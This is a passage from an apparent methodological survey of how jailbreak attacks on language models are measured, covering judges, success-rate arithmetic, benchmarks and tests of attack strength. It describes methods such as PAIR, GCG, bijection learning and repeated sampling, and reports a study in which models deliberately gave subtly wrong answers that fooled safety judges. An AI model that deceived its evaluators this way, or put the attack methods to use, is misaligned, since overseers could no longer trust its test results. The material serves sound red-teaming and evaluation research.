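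Souly and colleagues considered PAIR one of the few truly effective jailbreaks, yet it had the highest tax here. Both findings could be right, because the StrongREJECT rubric rewards answers that are specific and convincing, and a wrong answer can be both. Rewording may also damage an open-ended request less than an arithmetic problem. Huang and colleagues, who developed JailMeter, doubt that mathematics and biology questions faithfully represent real malicious requests. Nikolić and colleagues cite AgentHarm, a 2024 test of multi-step tasks, which found little loss of ability but used only one jailbreak. They suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training, so that researchers can measure the tax on harmful tasks with checkable results, such as cybersecurity tasks.

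### Invented answers

The jailbreak tax compares an attacked model with its original version. If the original model didn't know the real answer, an attack can draw out an invented one and still have no tax. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *“Not Aligned” is Not “Malicious”* that many jailbreaks reported in current tests may be hallucinations of this kind, which judges mistake for real safety failures.

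Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, tested for the missing knowledge directly, without jailbreaks. They wrote about 20,700 questions from facts about drugs, weapons and financial fraud in technical manuals and underground forums. They asked each multiple-choice question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and counted it as correct only if the model was right all three times.

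GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen 2.5 models passed this test on 46–62% of the questions when they answered without written reasoning at temperature 0. On true-or-false questions they scored 62–65%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Their answers to open questions contained only 17–24% of the expected key terms, although a correct answer in different words would also score badly.

The models chose the right option at least once in three attempts on 82–84% of the multiple-choice questions, which Yan and colleagues interpret as considerable hidden knowledge. But random guessing among four options would produce at least one right answer in three attempts 58% of the time (1 − (3/4)³ ≈ 0.58), so much of the increase could be luck.

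Yan and colleagues contrast these scores with six jailbreaks that, according to a GPT-4 judge, made models answer nearly all the requests in a standard test set. The contrast is suggestive but indirect, because the jailbreaks were tested on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B with different questions.

Their test of judges is more direct. They wrote 50 harmful answers based on real facts, then replaced the facts with false ones in stages while keeping the malicious tone of the opening and ending. Four language models judged the answers, each using five published sets of instructions. With no true facts left, 13 of the 20 combinations of model and instructions still flagged at least 80% of the answers as jailbreaks. With JailbreakBench's instructions, every model flagged 98–100%. One combination flagged none, but a judge that rarely flags anything would get the same result.

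A judge can check facts more easily if it knows what a correct answer contains. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that their judges lacked criteria specific to each request, so it provides scoring guidelines for each question. *JailMeter* argues that such guidelines can be too restrictive for open-ended requests.

### Deliberately wrong answers

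A model may also give a wrong answer when it could give the right one. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors that make it harmless. The bakery's assistant, for example, might list the real ingredients but swap the quantities of salt and sugar. The tendency varied unpredictably even within a model family, and the researchers found no clear cause. More capable models wrote more convincing fake answers, which fooled every judge tested that read only the replies.

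An unofficial summary on the website Paper Notes describes the experiments. The researchers told more than 80 models that they could refuse a harmful request, comply with it or pretend to comply. Grok-4 often chose to pretend, while Grok-3 rarely did. These results show how models behave when a prompt offers pretence as an option, but not how often they pretend without the suggestion. To test judges, the researchers instructed models to write convincing fakes and removed any refusals. StrongREJECT was among the judges that failed, even with GPT-5-mini applying its rubric.

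Panfilov and colleagues detected the fakes with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on the activations of models told to be honest or dishonest about the same facts. According to the summary, the probes flagged more than 99% of the fakes from three open models and fewer than 5% of ordinary replies.

Mathematics problems provided a check because their answers are known. If a model solves a problem about unicorns but fails the same problem about bombs, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. The probes were less accurate on these problems. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.49, while GPT-5 scored 0.47 by reading the models' written reasoning. The researchers also used a probe to alter a model's activations. Pushing them towards dishonesty raised the share of these wrong answers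 from about 52% to 96%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 5%. This is good evidence that the probe had found something that affects whether the model answers correctly, rather than only detecting a harmful topic.

Probes need white-box access, so outside testers can't use them on most commercial models. These testers can still use matched harmless questions to look for suspicious errors. But a wrong answer after a jailbreak could be deliberate or the result of confusion, so some of the drop in accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues measured on Claude may reflect deliberate errors. This matters for safety because a model that deliberately gives a false recipe might reveal the real one under a different attack.

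### When a wrong answer still counts

Some researchers count a jailbreak as successful even if the answer is wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues note that when a company policy or regulation defines unacceptable behaviour, an attack succeeds if an expert would judge that the reply breaks the rule. If the bakery forbids its assistant to help anyone obtain the recipe, a reply that tries to help but gets the oven temperature wrong may still break the rule. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* also counted compliance regardless of accuracy.

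This standard is easier to apply, because a labeller can recognise compliance without knowing chemistry. It also fits the purpose of a harmlessness test, since a model that answers a dangerous request has failed to refuse, whether or not the answer is accurate. Faulty instructions can also injure the person who follows them. But a success rate based on compliance doesn't measure how much the model would help a criminal, so a tester who makes claims about that help also has to measure accuracy.

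Even a correct answer may add little if the user could have found it elsewhere. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer within an hour. A high score on their test is therefore evidence that a jailbreak produces detailed answers, but not that those answers are hard to find elsewhere.

Even if a weak model's answers are inaccurate, a more capable model's may also be accurate enough to use. In further tests by Yan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered 26–44% of the multiple-choice questions correctly all three times, depending on the subject, compared with 67–70% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nikolić and colleagues found that, for most attacks, the tax was about the same across Llama 3.1 models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. If that pattern holds, a stronger model will still give more correct answers under attack. For example, a 40% tax would lower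 a weak model's accuracy from 20% to 12% and a strong model's from 90% to 54%.

Attackers can also choose the method that reduces accuracy the least, so the lowest jailbreak tax among the attacks that work matters more than the average. The jailbreak-tax experiments used models from 2024, and the leading models are now far more capable. Testers therefore need to measure the accuracy of jailbroken answers again on each new model.

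## Success rates, attempts and request sets

Two testers can run the same attack on the same model with the same judge and still report very different success rates. The rate also depends on how many replies they collect for each request, how they combine the verdicts and which requests they test.

### What the rate counts

Despite its name, an ASR usually counts base requests and not attacks, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. With n base requests and up to K replies to each, the usual formula is

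ASR = (number of requests with at least one successful reply)/n.

A tester might ask the bakery's assistant for ten secret recipes and sample 20 replies to each request. If 12 of the 200 replies give a recipe, and those 12 answer only three of the requests, then 6% of replies succeed but the ASR is 30%. Some benchmarks define ASR differently. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues calculate the share of attack prompts that succeed for each harmful behaviour.

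Readers need five further facts to interpret an ASR:

- the model's settings, including its exact version, system prompt, temperature and maximum reply length;
- the number of attempts per request;
- the stopping rule, which determines whether the attack ends at the first reply the judge flags or always uses every attempt;
- the selection rule, which determines how several verdicts become one, or which of several replies the judge sees;
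- the request set, and how the tester chose it.

Selection rules cause much of the confusion. Suppose the tester tries three wordings of each of four requests, with these results:

| | Biscuits | Cake | Bread | Jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Wording B | Failure | Success | Success | Failure |
| Wording C | Failure | Success | Failure | Failure |

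The three wordings succeed on 42% of requests on average, and the best one succeeds on 50%. At least one wording works for 75% of requests, and all three work for 25%. A paper could report any of these four figures as the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues found that one study used "Top-1" to mean the success of the best single template, while another used it to mean success on at least one attempt.

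The right choice depends on the attacker. The 75% rate applies to one who can try every wording, and the 50% rate to one who wants a single prompt to reuse. To measure how reliable an attack is, *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the strictest rule, which counts a request only if every attempt succeeds. Extra attempts lower the rate under this rule. A prompt that works 90% of the time has a 35% chance of working ten times in a row.

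The gaps between these figures can be large for real attacks. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, with many settings on 100 HarmBench requests. For PAIR, they combined the three published versions of the attacker's instructions with one, two or three rounds of revision. Bijection learning teaches the model a made-up code through examples and then sends the request in that code.

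| Attack and target | Settings tried | Average setting | Best setting | At least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

Maple and colleagues recommend publishing all three figures. They also propose measuring how atypical the best setting is with (best − average)/best, which is 0.425 for PAIR on Mistral.

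The average depends on which settings the tester includes. PAIR's average on Mistral was 59% with three rounds and fell to 39.7% only because the researchers also counted shorter runs, which have fewer chances to succeed. For the combined figure, the attacker gets one attempt per setting, so part of the rise from 81% to 100% may come from the 36 attempts rather than the variety of settings. Repeating the best setting 36 times would separate the two effects.

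### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each reply to a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One reply fails with probability 1 − p, so K replies all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

A judge's false alarms accumulate in the same way. The table compares a model that gives a harmful reply 1% of the time with one that never does, assuming the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies.

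| Attempts per request | 1% harmful, perfect judge | None harmful, judge with 1% false alarms | 1% harmful, judge with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 392 | 98.1% | 98.1% | Over 99.9% |

The second and third columns are identical, so a tester who looked only at the ASR couldn't tell whether the model sometimes fails or the judge sometimes errs. The stopping rule can add to the problem. If the attack stops at a false alarm and a person later rejects that reply, the request counts as a failed attack, although a later attempt might have succeeded.

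The formula applies to a single request, and testers can't use the average p for a whole request set in it, because requests differ. Suppose each of ten recipe requests succeeds on 2% of attempts. After 50 attempts at each, the expected ASR is 64%. If one request succeeds on 20% of attempts and the other nine never do, the average is still 2%, but the expected ASR after 50 attempts is 10%. A single-reply test has the same expected result in both cases.

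### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates the chances of survival for patients in general. They set two conditions for comparing ASRs.

Comparing attack success rates (ASRs) requires two things. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. For example, if more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on an old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better. The second is measurement validity, meaning that each ASR must measure its probability accurately. The judge has to apply the intended definition of harm, and the requests have to represent those the tester cares about. A clear definition isn't enough to meet either condition. The researchers give the example of a test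 that counts any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe. Anyone could apply this test without error, but it has nothing to do with safety.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG had an ASR of 31%, and Generation Exploitation had 89%. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings used to sample replies. For each request, the original study drew eight replies with each of 49 settings, or 392 replies, and a scoring model picked the most harmful one for the judge. For GCG, the study ran 500 steps of search and judged a single reply. With 392 attempts, a request that succeeds only 1% of the time is almost certain to count as a success, so the two figures don't show which attack is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts as well, by testing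 suffixes from 392 of its 500 steps.

They also reran the sampling experiment with 49 replies per request at every setting, to find out whether the settings themselves mattered. On the 13B model, about 20% of single replies succeeded at all but the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a single attempt, but others that had almost no chance gained a small one, so 49 attempts could produce a success. The average success rate per attempt stayed about the same while the ASR rose, as in the two sets of recipe requests.

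### Asking again without an attack

If repetition alone raises the ASR, a jailbreak should have to do better than repeating the unchanged request. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this using 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues had given each jailbreak about 50 attempts but had sent each unchanged request only once, with an ASR of 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each unchanged request at temperature 2.0, the ASR was 83%. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88%, and most were below 60%.

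The 83% is probably too high as an estimate of harmful replies. It came from a different judge from the one Chu and colleagues used, and Nguyen and colleagues later used the same classifier in a similar experiment. They sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, at the common default temperature of 0.8. In their main benchmark, none of these requests had succeeded on a single attempt. After 100 attempts, the success rate depended heavily on who or what judged the replies:

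| Judge | Requests with a success in 100 replies |
|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 100% |
| The classifier used by Chouldechova and colleagues | 80% |
| Language model with StrongREJECT's rubric | 50% |
| Informal reading by one researcher | About 42% |

Some of the replies were incoherent text that contained words from the request, and temperature 2.0 probably produces more of these. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* used StrongREJECT as the judge and found that success from plain repetition on Llama 3.1 8B peaked near temperature 1, then dropped sharply at higher temperatures as replies stopped making sense. One study therefore found more success at high temperatures and the other found less. The difference in models could explain this, but so could a classifier that accepts nonsense.

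Even the lowest figure in the table matters for safety because, if the informal reading is roughly right, a model that refused every request the first time gave at least one harmful reply to about two-fifths of them when each was sent 100 times. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who reports success over K attempts also report the result of sending the plain request K times. Best-of-N, which changes the spelling at random before each attempt, is a stronger baseline.

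### Requests that break no policy

The choice of requests can also make a measurement less valid. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, to break the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Yet when each request was sent once without any jailbreak, 31–52% succeeded, depending on the model, and 80–94% did in some categories, so either the models were very unsafe or the requests weren't harmful.

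Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that many of the requests in Chu and colleagues' set did not clearly ask for prohibited material. One request in the adult-content category asked how subscription websites charge their customers. They also compared the ten political requests with the OpenAI policy likely to have been in force at the time. Answering one would clearly have violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two clearly complied. Several asked only whether the model could help with a campaign, without naming a candidate or cause, so a model could say yes without producing any forbidden material. In the sample replies that Chu and colleagues supplied, Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation.

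The original study reported that jailbreaks worked best on political requests, with success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban. If most of those requests weren't clearly forbidden, the high rate is weak evidence of a safety failure. Comparing categories is also a problem, because no one has checked that the requests in each are equally hard to get past a model's training. A model might appear more vulnerable on one subject only because the requests about it are milder.

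### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

HarmBench and JailbreakBench are attempts to give researchers a common set of requests and rules. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different ways of testing attacks in earlier papers, with little overlap in the methods compared. They wrote 510 requests for HarmBench, based on the usage policies of four AI companies:

- 200 plain text requests;
- 100 requests for copyrighted text;
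- 100 requests that come with supporting material, such as a description of a person;
- 110 requests that come with an image.

HarmBench removed or rewrote requests that many people would make for good reasons. A request to write encryption software, for example, could come from an attacker planning to lock someone's files, but it far more often comes from an ordinary developer. HarmBench was also meant to include some requests whose answers a search engine wouldn't supply. In a small check, one researcher took 20 random requests from each set and spent ten minutes searching for an answer to each. The searches succeeded for 50% of the requests sampled from AdvBench, an older collection, but for none of those sampled from HarmBench's requests with supporting material.

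HarmBench reserves 410 requests for the final test and lets developers tune attacks and defences only on the other 100. It also fixes the reply length and uses greedy decoding. These rules make results easier to reproduce, but greedy decoding misses harmful replies that the model would give only occasionally.

The first comparison covered 18 attacks and 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked well on all of them. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones in the same family, though robustness differed substantially between families.

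*JailbreakBench* (2024) offers a smaller set of 100 requests in ten categories from OpenAI's policy. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues took 45 from earlier collections and wrote the other 55, checking that each was distinct and that a model could fulfil it in text. Each request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a question about past charity frauds. A defence that blocks both is probably reacting to the topic instead of the intent.

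JailbreakBench standardises the system prompts, chat templates and decoding settings, and stores the prompts, replies, verdicts and query counts that researchers submit. It leaves the attack method open because a good attack may need changes for each defence.

Its leaderboard shows that query counts also need a definition. For GCG against Llama 2 with a perplexity filter, it lists an average of 12.8 million queries, although the attack used 256,000 per request. That is 25.6 million queries over 100 requests, and dividing this total by two successes would give the listed figure. For the same run, the average per success can therefore be fifty times the average per request.

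Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B as their judge after testing six candidates on 300 replies. It agreed with the human majority 90.7% of the time and wrongly flagged 11.6% of harmless replies. That error rate may be acceptable with one reply per request but not with ten, because each harmless reply is another chance for a false flag.

Papers that name the same benchmark can use different request sets. The Best-of-N study used 159 HarmBench requests, Geisler and colleagues used 200, and *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* used the first 100. Maple and colleagues also used 100, but chose them to match the proportions of the seven harm categories.

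### Two attacks that changed places

Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the number and arrangement of attempts can affect a ranking. They compared DeepInception, the science-fiction attack from their comparison of judges, with a rewriting attack that has the target model reword the request repeatedly. Both attacks were run on Vicuna, with the same 50 requests and the same rubric judge throughout.

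| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 32% with one reply | 64% with five searches of up to five rounds each |
| Revised rules | 66% with five replies | 16% with one search of up to five rounds |

Rewriting led DeepInception by 32 percentage points under the original rules and trailed it by 50 under the revised ones. The original rules favoured rewriting, which could generate up to 25 replies against DeepInception's one. The revised rules aren't entirely fair either, because rewriting lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its replies, and the limit on replies doesn't count the model calls it uses to reword and check prompts. The researchers ran each version only once, so they don't claim that the exact gaps would recur.

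DeepInception's improvement also shows how much requests differ in their chance of success. If every request had a 32% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would have given an ASR of about 85%. The observed ASR was 66%, probably because some requests hardly ever succeeded.

Even when two attacks get the same number of attempts, which one succeeds more often can depend on that number. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, with the random text changes used in Best-of-N. On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeded more often with a single attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%. Neither attack is better in general,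 so a comparison has to specify the number of attempts or show how the success rate changes with it.

### Estimating success with fewer attempts

A tester who has saved more replies than a comparison needs can calculate the ASR for a smaller number without new queries. Suppose the tester has m replies to a request, of which k succeeded, and wants to know the chance of at least one success in n attempts. The answer is the chance that n replies drawn at random from the saved ones include a success:

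1 − C(m − k, n)/C(m, n).

Here C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n replies from m, and C(m − k, n) is the number of ways to choose n replies that are all failures. With m = 10, k = 2 and n = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three replies, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Averaging the estimates over all requests gives the ASR for three attempts.

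*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* uses this estimator when an attack has more saved replies than the comparison requires. Feng and colleagues trace it to a 2021 study of programs written by language models, which estimated how often at least one of several programs would work.

A more obvious method is to estimate p as k/m, here 20%, and calculate 1 − 0.8³, which gives 49%, but this method's estimates are too low on average. The combinatorial estimate is right on average if the replies are independent and the tester collected all m of them regardless of the results. Testers can't use it directly on an attack that stopped at its first success, because the stopping rule determined both m and k.

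### Predicting success with more attempts

The combinatorial estimate works only when n, the number of attempts being predicted, is no larger than m, the number sampled. To predict success over 1,000 attempts from 100, a tester has to make an assumption about requests that haven't succeeded. Assuming that they never will can underestimate the success rate, because a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts but would almost certainly produce at least one in 1,000.

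Feng and colleagues assume instead that the success probabilities of the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit its two parameters, α and β, to the number of successes for each request. When N is large, the share of requests that still haven't succeeded after N attempts is then roughly proportional to N^(−α). This gives a prediction from the ASR already measured at n attempts:

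ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if 60% of recipe requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted ASR at 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%. The parameter α is low when many requests have very small chances of success, and the ASR then rises slowly.

The researchers used results from 100 attempts to predict results for 1,000, and tested this with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method, whose predictions were too low in nearly every case.

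Predictions over a longer range depend more on the assumed distribution. The beta distribution produces a power law because of its shape near zero, whereas *Escaping Alignment* uses a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the success probabilities follow a bell curve. Both distributions can fit the same 100 attempts but lead to different predictions about requests that succeed once in a million attempts, where the tester has no data.

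Another study had found that success eventually rises faster with repeated attempts than a power law predicts. *Escaping Alignment* attributes this to the limited number of requests. A set of 100 requests has a hardest one. If each attempt at it succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which eventually shrinks faster than any power law. A larger set would probably include harder requests, so it would take more attempts before success departed from the power law.

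### Sampling during a search

Attacks that search for a better prompt usually use nearly all their computation on the search. A standard GCG run generates only one reply, at the end, which accounts for less than 0.01% of its computation. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* examines whether attackers would do better to search less and sample more replies.

The researchers saved every intermediate prompt from five attacks on four open models, then sampled replies to each at temperature 0.7. One GCG step used as much computation as sampling 92 replies, and one round of PAIR used as much as sampling 35. With the same total computation, searching less and sampling more raised the ASR by up to 37 percentage points. The most efficient mix of search and sampling for matching the original attacks' results used 100 to 200 replies per request and could cut computation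 by up to a factor of 100.

The table shows ASRs for GCG after 250 steps with the usual fixed opening as its target.

| Target model | One reply | 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover from harmful openings | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when the attacker samples one reply, but less safe when the attacker samples 50. The researchers attribute this to Gemma's harmful replies being rare but severe. The model trained to recover from harmful openings, a defence described by Qi and colleagues, looks nearly as robust as the one with circuit breakers until the attacker samples 50 times.

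The number of replies can also change which objective looks best. One version of GCG makes the first word of the reply as unpredictable as possible, without aiming for any particular opening. On Llama 3.1, it had a lower ASR than the version that aims for a fixed opening when each was given one reply (29% vs. 37%), but a higher ASR with 50 replies (84% vs. 79%).

They also checked whether the searches had improved the prompts, by comparing the prompt from each step with the first prompt, using the same number of samples for each. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR improved their prompts consistently. For the other attacks, much of the apparent progress may have come from getting another try at each step. On two of the models, however, one attack started from handwritten templates that already worked well, which left it little room to improve.

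These figures rely on StrongREJECT with a threshold of 0.5, the same threshold at which *A Coin Flip for Safety* found many false alarms. Some of the increase from one reply to 50 may therefore come from the judge's errors. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, since extra attempts can't reduce the number of real successes.

### A fair comparison

*Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a success rate as a property of the model, attack, defence, requests and judge together. A comparison of two attacks should change only the attack. The following steps combine that principle with the recommendations of Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues.

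1. Write down the claim before running anything. "Attack A obtains more of the bakery's recipes than attack B within 50 replies" is a claim that an experiment can test. "Attack A is stronger" is too vague.
2. Publish the list of requests and the policy that makes them harmful. Read each one and remove any that the model could answer without breaking the policy. Tune the attacks on a separate set.
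3. Use the same model version, system prompt, temperature and reply length for both attacks. If customers receive sampled replies, sample them in the test.
4. Give both attacks the same maximum number of replies from the target. Count replies used during the search as well as those at the end. Record gradient steps and calls to other models separately, because equal numbers of replies don't mean equal computation. If both attacks use a helper model to write prompts, use the same one, since Hong and colleagues found that this choice affects success.
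5. Send the unchanged requests the same number of times under the same settings, and report the result beside those of the attacks.
6. Save every reply in order. If the budget allows, continue after the first success, so that others can calculate the ASR for smaller numbers of attempts. Report several points, such as 1, 10 and 50 attempts.
7. Have the same judge score the saved replies from both attacks, then check its errors by hand for each attack.
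8. Repeat the whole experiment with new random seeds. Extra replies within one run don't show how much the search itself varies.
9. Compare the results request by request. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, 12 succeed only with attack A and 4 only with attack B. The ASRs differ by eight percentage points, but if the attacks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time.

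## Testing an attack on problems with known solutions

A fair comparison can show which of two attacks finds more harmful replies, but both may miss most of the inputs that would work. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), which treats prompting as a problem in control theory, notes that finding a prompt proves the model can produce a given output. Searching therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can produce. To learn how much an attack misses, a tester can run it on problems known to have solutions, where any failure is due to the attack.

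### Planting a weakness in a classifier

The idea comes from research on images. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a claim of robustness to a mathematical proof. A reader can reject a proof by finding a faulty step, without disproving the theorem. Similarly, a reviewer should be able to reject the evidence for a defence without breaking the defence.

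Their test changes a defended classifier as little as possible while guaranteeing that it has a weakness. For each image, the tester takes these steps:

1. Make many copies with small random changes, all well inside the limit on how much an attacker may alter the image. Make at least one more copy that differs by exactly the limit.
2. Run all the copies through every layer of the classifier except the last.
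3. Train a new last layer to give one label to the original and the mildly altered copies, and another label to the copies at the limit. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier.
5. Try random changes as well, about as many as the attack makes queries.

Each copy at the limit is a valid adversarial example, so a strong attack should succeed on nearly every image. Zimmermann and colleagues required a 95% success rate to pass and tested the attacks that researchers had used to evaluate 13 published defences. Stronger attacks eventually broke all 13 defences, and 11 of the original attacks failed the test.

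One attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images because a bug in the evaluation code let some of the model's internal statistics change while it ran. With the bug fixed and 75 search steps instead of 20, the attack scored 100% on the test and cut the real defence's accuracy under attack from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

The test wrongly passed two evaluations. In one, the attack worked, but the researchers had aimed it away from the classifier's prediction instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The modified classifier labels every original image correctly, so this error had no effect in the test. In the other, random changes succeeded on more than 75% of the images, so the test was too easy to be informative.

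By contrast, four of the stronger attacks failed the test even though they had broken the real defences. Any break that a weak attack finds is still real, but its failure to find one is poor evidence that a defence is robust.

### Comparing an attack with brute force

A tester can also look for existing weaknesses. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) did this by brute force in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, too many to try every combination, so they allowed changes in only one to six directions and tested a grid of points. The grid had 1,001 points for one direction and up to 531,441 for six, with nine values per direction. They then ran PGD, the standard gradient attack, within the same directions.

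They compared an ordinary classifier with one that used k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the strongest signals in a layer. The table shows how many of the vulnerable images each method found. An image counts as vulnerable if at least one method broke it.

| Classifier | Grid | Random points | PGD, one start | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
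| k-Winners-Take-All | 95% | 88% | 63% | 91% |

PGD with 20 starts found every vulnerable image on the undefended classifier but missed 9% on the defended one, and 17% when the search used six directions. Lucas and colleagues concluded that the defence made adversarial examples harder to find with gradients but no rarer.

This comparison is simplest when the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so they recommend testing a version of each defence with its randomness fixed. For a chat model, greedy decoding fixes the randomness.

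### The GPT-2 tests

Carlini and colleagues adapted the brute-force method to text. Two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, had mostly failed to make Vicuna produce toxic words, and the researchers wanted to know whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak. If they had chosen a target output in advance, brute force might never have found an input that produced it. They therefore worked backwards, using GPT-2:

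1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia and keep it fixed. It will come immediately before the model's output.
2. Put many different token sequences in front of it, and record what GPT-2 outputs each time. If there are too many possible sequences, try a random sample of one million.
3. Keep the fixed text if the output is nearly always the same but occasionally different.
4. Choose the rarest output as the target. Its prevalence is 10⁻⁶, meaning that about one sequence in a million produces it.
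5. Give the attack the fixed text and the target, but not the sequence that worked. The attack passes if it finds any sequence that produces the target.

For example, GPT-2 almost always outputs "Obama" after the fixed text "Barack". But if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model is likely to output a closing bracket instead. An attack that targets the closing bracket has to find that prefix or another with the same effect.

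The researchers built eight sets of cases, which differed in how many tokens the attacker could choose (2, 5, 10 or 20) and how many output tokens it had to produce. They also repeated the test with extra tokens for the attacker. "Five times" means 50 tokens in a case designed for 10. The table shows average pass rates.

| Tokens for the attacker | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
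| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scored 100% by design, because the researchers kept only targets that it had already reached. ARCA failed in nearly nine cases out of ten, and it still failed in more than two-thirds with ten times as many tokens.

If a tester initially thinks a model is 50% likely to be robust, the failure of an attack with an 11.1% pass rate raises that probability only to 53%. At ARCA's best pass rate, 30.6%, it would rise to 59%. ARCA's failure against Vicuna was therefore very weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

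### What the pass rates can't show

This calculation assumes that the pass rate on GPT-2 equals the attack's strength against a chat model, which may not be true. Carlini and colleagues argued that GPT-2 is easier to attack, so an attack that fails there is unlikely to do better on a model trained to be harmless. But the task matters as well as the model. Zou and colleagues found that AutoPrompt failed on most exact strings with Vicuna but got the model to attempt nearly every harmful request. An attack on a harmful request can succeed with any of many replies, whereas each GPT-2 case has only one acceptable output, and the words next to that output push the model towards a different one.

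A high pass rate would also be limited evidence that an attack works. Random sampling can reach all the target outputs in a million tries. The inputs that break a well-trained chat model may be far rarer, perhaps one sequence in 10³⁰, so an attack could solve every GPT-2 case and still miss them. The targets are also harmless, so GPT-2 hasn't been trained to avoid them, and the test doesn't show whether an attack can overcome a refusal. Carlini and colleagues regarded passing as a minimum requirement for a reliable attack.

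Their results would be easier to interpret with a random baseline like the one Zimmermann and colleagues used. If the prevalence is exactly one in a million, at least one of a million new random guesses would succeed 63% of the time, far more often than ARCA did. That comparison may be unfair because ARCA may have used far fewer runs of the model.

The method is also limited by the compute it needs. Carlini and colleagues used only GPT-2 because brute force took so much computation. A million runs is about four times what a standard GCG attack uses, so testing one fixed text would be feasible on a larger model today, but many texts produce no suitable rare output. A longer target or a lower prevalence soon makes brute force impractical.

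Later attacks don't seem to have gone through these tests. Carlini and Nasr, who helped build the tests, also worked on GCG with Zou and colleagues, but the team reported GCG's results on a new set of harmful strings. Those strings were 3 to 44 tokens long, the attacker could use 20 tokens, and nobody knew in advance whether each string had a solution. GCG failed on 43% of the strings with Llama 2, but some of those could be strings that no 20-token input can produce.

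### Random strings as targets

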